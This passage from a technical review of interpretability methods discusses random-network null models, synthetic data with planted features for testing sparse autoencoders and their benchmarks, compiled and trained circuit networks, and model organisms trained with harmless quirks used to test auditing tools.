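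A different experiment tells the candidate circuits apart. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one.

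### What if a random network matches?

One objection to using random networks as nulls is that a random network still transforms its input in structured ways, so a finding can be true of both the trained network and the random one. Zhong and Andreas (2024) provide good evidence for this in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They froze the random layers of small transformers and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. The networks typically reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and recalling which value had followed a marker earlier in the text.

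In the recall task, attention patterns in the network with random layers resembled those of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Trained transformers use the same mechanism, and it seems to perform the recall in both kinds of network, so its presence in a network with random layers is not a reason to dismiss it as an artifact.

These networks weren't entirely random, however. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy fell to 18% on recall and 0.4% on new modular addition problems. The random layers could perform the computations only with embeddings that had been trained to work with them. The null with trained embeddings uses embeddings from the original model, which haven't adapted to the random layers, so it will usually miss abilities of this kind.

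*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* makes a similar objection with images of single handwritten digits. A map of the pixels that matter to a trained classifier should highlight the digit. A random network's map may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the image. The two maps can therefore match even though the trained network's map is correct.

The remedy is a task whose right answer differs from what the input alone would produce. The same paper placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a classifier to label the pair by the espresso. The random network's map highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's highlighted only the espresso. For probes, Méloux and colleagues suggest using a label that a linear probe can't read from the words themselves.

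If a random network gives the same result as the trained model, the result can occur without the learned weights that the null model removed. The result is therefore not evidence that those weights produce the property, though the model may still have that property, as with sentiment in BERT.

Even this conclusion requires the results to match closely, and a non-significant difference can occur even when they don't. If probe accuracy varies by three percentage points from one random network to the next, a real advantage of two points will usually not be statistically significant.

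## What can synthetic data with known answers establish?

A null model shows what a method returns when a property is absent. Researchers also need to know what the method returns when the property is present. They usually can't check this in a real network, because they don't know what the network represents, but they can check it with data they make themselves. The most direct design uses two artificial datasets, one with the claimed property and one without, matched as closely as possible in size, means and covariance. If the method returns the same result on both, that result is not evidence for the property.

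### Shared and separate truth directions

Take the claim that a model uses one truth direction for several topics. Suppose each activation has two coordinates with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. On topic one, activations for true statements average (1, 0) and those for false statements average (−1, 0). In world A, topic two has the same averages. In world B, topic two's averages are (0, 1) for true statements and (0, −1) for false ones, so each topic has its own direction.

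| Analysis | World A, shared direction | World B, separate directions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted and tested on the same topic | 84% | 84% |
| New probe after ablating each topic's own difference in means | 50% | 50% |
| One probe fitted on both topics together | 84% | 76% |
| Probe fitted on topic one, tested on topic two | 84% | 50% |

Erasure gives 50% accuracy in both worlds, as follows from the theorem about equal class means. The joint probe beats chance in both. In world B it points along (1, 1), which puts each class mean 0.71 standard deviations from the boundary. Only transfer distinguishes the two worlds. It beats chance in world A but not in world B, where the probe trained on topic one relies on a coordinate that contains only noise on topic two.

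The design also covers directions that partly overlap. If the two topics' directions are 60° apart, the probe trained on topic one picks up half the separation on topic two and scores 69%. A transfer score of 69% on real data could therefore mean that the directions partly overlap, or that the topics share a direction but topic two has more noise.

The two worlds are not yet fully matched, because topic two varies most along the first coordinate in A and along the second in B. We can match them by adding 1 or −1 at random to the second coordinate of each topic-two activation in A, and to the first coordinate in B. Without labels, topic two then has the same four clusters in both worlds, centred on (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Transfer still gives 84% and 50%, but a method that never uses labels, such as principal components or an SAE, must return the same output in both worlds apart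 from sampling error. Its output can be evidence for or against the claim only after someone compares it with the labels.

Even a perfect match doesn't establish that the shared direction in a real model represents truth, because a direction that represents common opinion could transfer just as well.

### Planted features that SAEs miss

To test SAEs this way, one can plant a set of features in the data. Many researchers think networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations that fit this description exactly. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, so every SAE had the right size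 and sparsity for the data.

Recovery was measured as each planted feature's cosine similarity with the closest vector in the SAE's dictionary. The closest of 3,200 random vectors would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a planted feature.

When all the features fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and nested (Matryoshka) SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to recover them, and the other three types reconstructed the data in a different way. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative reconstructions.

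In a more realistic version, features fired on anywhere from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. All four types reconstructed the data equally well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%.

The features the SAEs found were almost all among the most frequent. Differences in firing rates explain much of this. With rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over that range, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the rarer half for only 0.7%. An SAE could ignore that rarer half and lose less than 1% of the variance. This can't explain the results in the version with equal rates, where all features were equally worth learning.

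### When does a feature count as recovered?

Whether a feature counts as recovered also depends on a threshold. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on planted features with three random seeds. At the standard cosine threshold, 55% of the features counted as recovered with some seeds and not with others, but the average of the features' best cosines changed by at most 0.0054. Most of the apparent instability therefore came from features close to the threshold, which reporting the average alongside the count would reveal.

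A high cosine between a planted feature and a dictionary vector doesn't show that the matching latent fires when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, planted features in a very small network and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with some dictionary vector was at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 recovered features had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a degraded SAE.

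Opposite features are one cause. Suppose a network stores one feature at (1, 0) and another at (−1, 0), and the SAE has a latent with the vector (1, 0). The second feature's cosine with that vector is −1, which counts as a perfect match if the sign is ignored. But ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the latent is off whenever only the second feature is present. Someone monitoring the latent would miss the second feature, although they could still steer it by subtracting the latent's vector.

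### Features that overlap and depend on each other

Planted features that fire independently leave out much of what makes real activations difficult. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranges 10,880 of them in trees. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, and siblings never fire together, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". Other features are correlated, and an average of 34 features are active at once. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs trained on language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

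No type of SAE did very well. Nested SAEs had the best latents, which detected their matching features with an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was linearly available. Nested SAEs were relatively poor at reconstruction, as they are on real models.

Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction of all the types but poor latents. This type picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. To find out why it had good reconstruction but poor latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the planted features' behaviour the same. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. Other SAEs then explained less of the variance, but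 Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their dictionary vectors and firing patterns matched the planted features less well. They were reducing the error by using accidental overlaps between features. On a real model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction.

Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, since 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and argue that SAEs need to handle having too few latents.

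### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

Planted features can also show whether a benchmark measures what it should. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) used them to check three of the tests in *SAEBench*. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on data from *SynthSAEBench*, then added a perfect oracle and three controls with random weights or shuffled dictionary vectors. The oracle's dictionary consisted of the 4,096 most frequent true features, and its latents fired exactly when those features did.

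A good benchmark should put the oracle first and rank the others by how well they match the planted features. The table shows the rank correlation between each benchmark's score and the match between dictionary vectors and true features. The last column is a negative control that uses features so rare that the SAEs aren't expected to learn them, so its correlations should be near zero.

| Benchmark | Latents used or removed | Features the SAE should have | Features it should lack |
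|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | +0.65 | Not tested |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | Not tested |

Sparse probing tracked quality reasonably well, but it soon stopped distinguishing good SAEs from each other, since with 16 latents nearly every trained SAE was over 99% accurate on single features. Targeted probe perturbation had no relation to quality at its usual setting of 10 latents. Spurious correlation removal looked acceptable at that setting but ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the last two scores fell during training when 500 latents were removed, as if the SAEs were getting worse.

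Given these results, the trained network's advantage on sparse probing is still informative in the earlier comparison between SAEs from trained Pythia-1B and SAEs from its untrained weights. Its advantage on spurious correlation removal is less informative than it first appeared, as is the random network's surprising lead on targeted probe perturbation.

This check could not cover automated descriptions or causal editing, because planted features have no meaning in English and there is no language model to edit. The results also depend somewhat on the planted data. When Chanin varied the artificial model, the correlation for the spurious correlation removal metric at its usual setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10.

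### Why failure is more informative than success

All of these datasets assume that features are straight directions that add together. Real models may also represent things along curves, or in ways that nobody has thought to plant. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that nobody knows the right number of features for a language model, or how correlated they should be. Recovering planted features therefore shows only that a method works if the model resembles the data. But if a method fails when its own assumptions hold exactly, it is unlikely to succeed when they hold approximately.

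Suppose that half of all methods work on real models, that these methods pass a planted test 95% of the time, and that the other methods pass it 60% of the time because the test is easier than reality. Passing the test then raises the probability that a method works from 50% to 61%, while failing lowers it to 11%.

This argument works only if the planted data is easier than a real model, which isn't guaranteed. In the experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, two features typically have a cosine of about 0.1. Reading one active feature along its own direction therefore picks up interference from the other 19 active features of about 0.1 × √19 ≈ 0.44 times a typical feature's strength. The same calculation for *SynthSAEBench* gives about 0.21. The smaller dataset is more crowded, so a less crowded network might be easier for an SAE. But TopK succeeded when features fired at equal rates,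 so the crowding didn't make recovery impossible.

### Known concepts in a real model

Researchers can avoid assuming a form of representation by putting the known answers in text and running a real model on it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar that sets the values of four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or fantasy). They could control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, keeping both models fixed, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations.

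The SAEs scored well on standard measures of disentanglement. Most latents carried information about only one concept, though each concept was spread over many latents. One might therefore expect that adjusting a latent would change the sentiment without changing the tense.

To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the most influential latent for a concept to five times its maximum and measured the effect with probes at the final layer. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the total change in the values of all other concepts. The score averaged between 0.25 and 0.33 for most SAEs. With eight other values, a score of 0.30 means they moved on average about 42% as much as the target. Good disentanglement scores did not predict selective steering.

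Raising the planted correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to most of the selectivity scores, so the side effects don't come mainly from concepts that occurred together in the SAE's training data. The high steering strength may cause some of the side effects.

Mueller and colleagues also found that the effect of steering two latents together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.93. They take this to mean that the latents act on separate subspaces, but a linear readout gives the same result for any two vectors, even parallel ones. If one vector raises a score by 2 and another raises it by 1, adding both raises it by 3. The additivity is therefore better evidence that the model responds almost linearly than that the subspaces are separate. It also doesn't make the latents selective, because side effects can add up too.

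### Networks with a built-in mechanism

Researchers can know which concepts a text contains without knowing the mechanism a model uses to process it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs directly into transformer weights, which produces networks whose mechanism is known. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP marks each token as "x" or not, and an attention head then averages the marks. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others, so a researcher can compare an interpretability tool's answer with the program line by line.

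Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and their features don't overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It encoded position as a single number, while the original used one dimension per possible position, so the program no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar" for a method.

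Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained ordinary transformers to follow a known circuit. Training has three goals:

- The network gives the right answers.
- When the researchers swap in a circuit component's activation from another input, the output changes as it would in the program.
- When they swap a component outside the circuit, the output stays the same.

Without the third goal, components outside the circuit often also affected the output. The method produced 86 small networks whose weights were distributed much like those of normally trained networks.

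These networks can settle previously unclear comparisons. Two methods for finding circuits, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, had scored about the same on circuits that people had worked out by hand. On 16 of the new networks, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). But part of its advantage may come from the test. ACDC intervenes on activations directly, while Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that their training had left the networks with very small gradients. Another gradient method, which averages gradients over several steps, did about as well as ACDC.

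Using these networks to test causal methods is also somewhat circular. They were trained to respond correctly to swaps, so a swapping test should accept the built-in circuit. Checking whether the test also accepts a wrong circuit is more informative.

Training a network to follow a program often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to extend the collection, starting from 30 candidate programs. For 21 of them, the trained transformer didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. The remaining eight may be unusually easy to learn, so methods tested on them could look better than they are.

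### Models trained to have a known trait

Full-sized language models are too complicated to compile, so researchers train one to have a particular trait, call it a model organism, and test whether interpretability tools can find the trait. The known answer is then a behaviour. Researchers don't know how the model represents that behaviour, and the representation depends on the training method they used.

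In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues reported on 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models within each group showed their quirk about equally often. This matters because a stronger quirk would be easier to find regardless of the training method.

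Even so, the tools' success varied widely between training methods. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, usually did worst on models that had learned the quirk during a normal stage of training, from preference data edited to contain it. It usually did better on models trained on the quirk afterwards. The other training methods ranked differently from quirk to quirk and between the two base models. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed little for the cake quirk, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences.

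Szablewski and colleagues then trained new "student" models on the first models' answers. When the quirk was equally strong in both, the oracle identified it 16.3% of the time in the students and 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models. One possible reason is that the original training texts had an unnatural style that left traces in the activations, and the students were not trained on those texts.

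They also included a version of the two-world check. To measure how often a tool would seem to find a quirk by accident, they scored its output on models that had a different quirk. The oracle almost never passed by accident, but many scores from the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, were no better than this baseline.

Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models from this collection. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In a second collection, they retrained 80 models with a gentler method, and those whose general abilities improved most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. These results may not conflict with the finding that more realistic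 training hides quirks, since that finding was clearest for the oracle and for steering. A method's score on one model organism therefore depends partly on how that model was trained.

The tools generally did better when they could compare the modified model with the unmodified base model, which lacks the trait. Someone auditing a model that picked up a trait in ordinary training usually has no matching model without the trait to compare it with.
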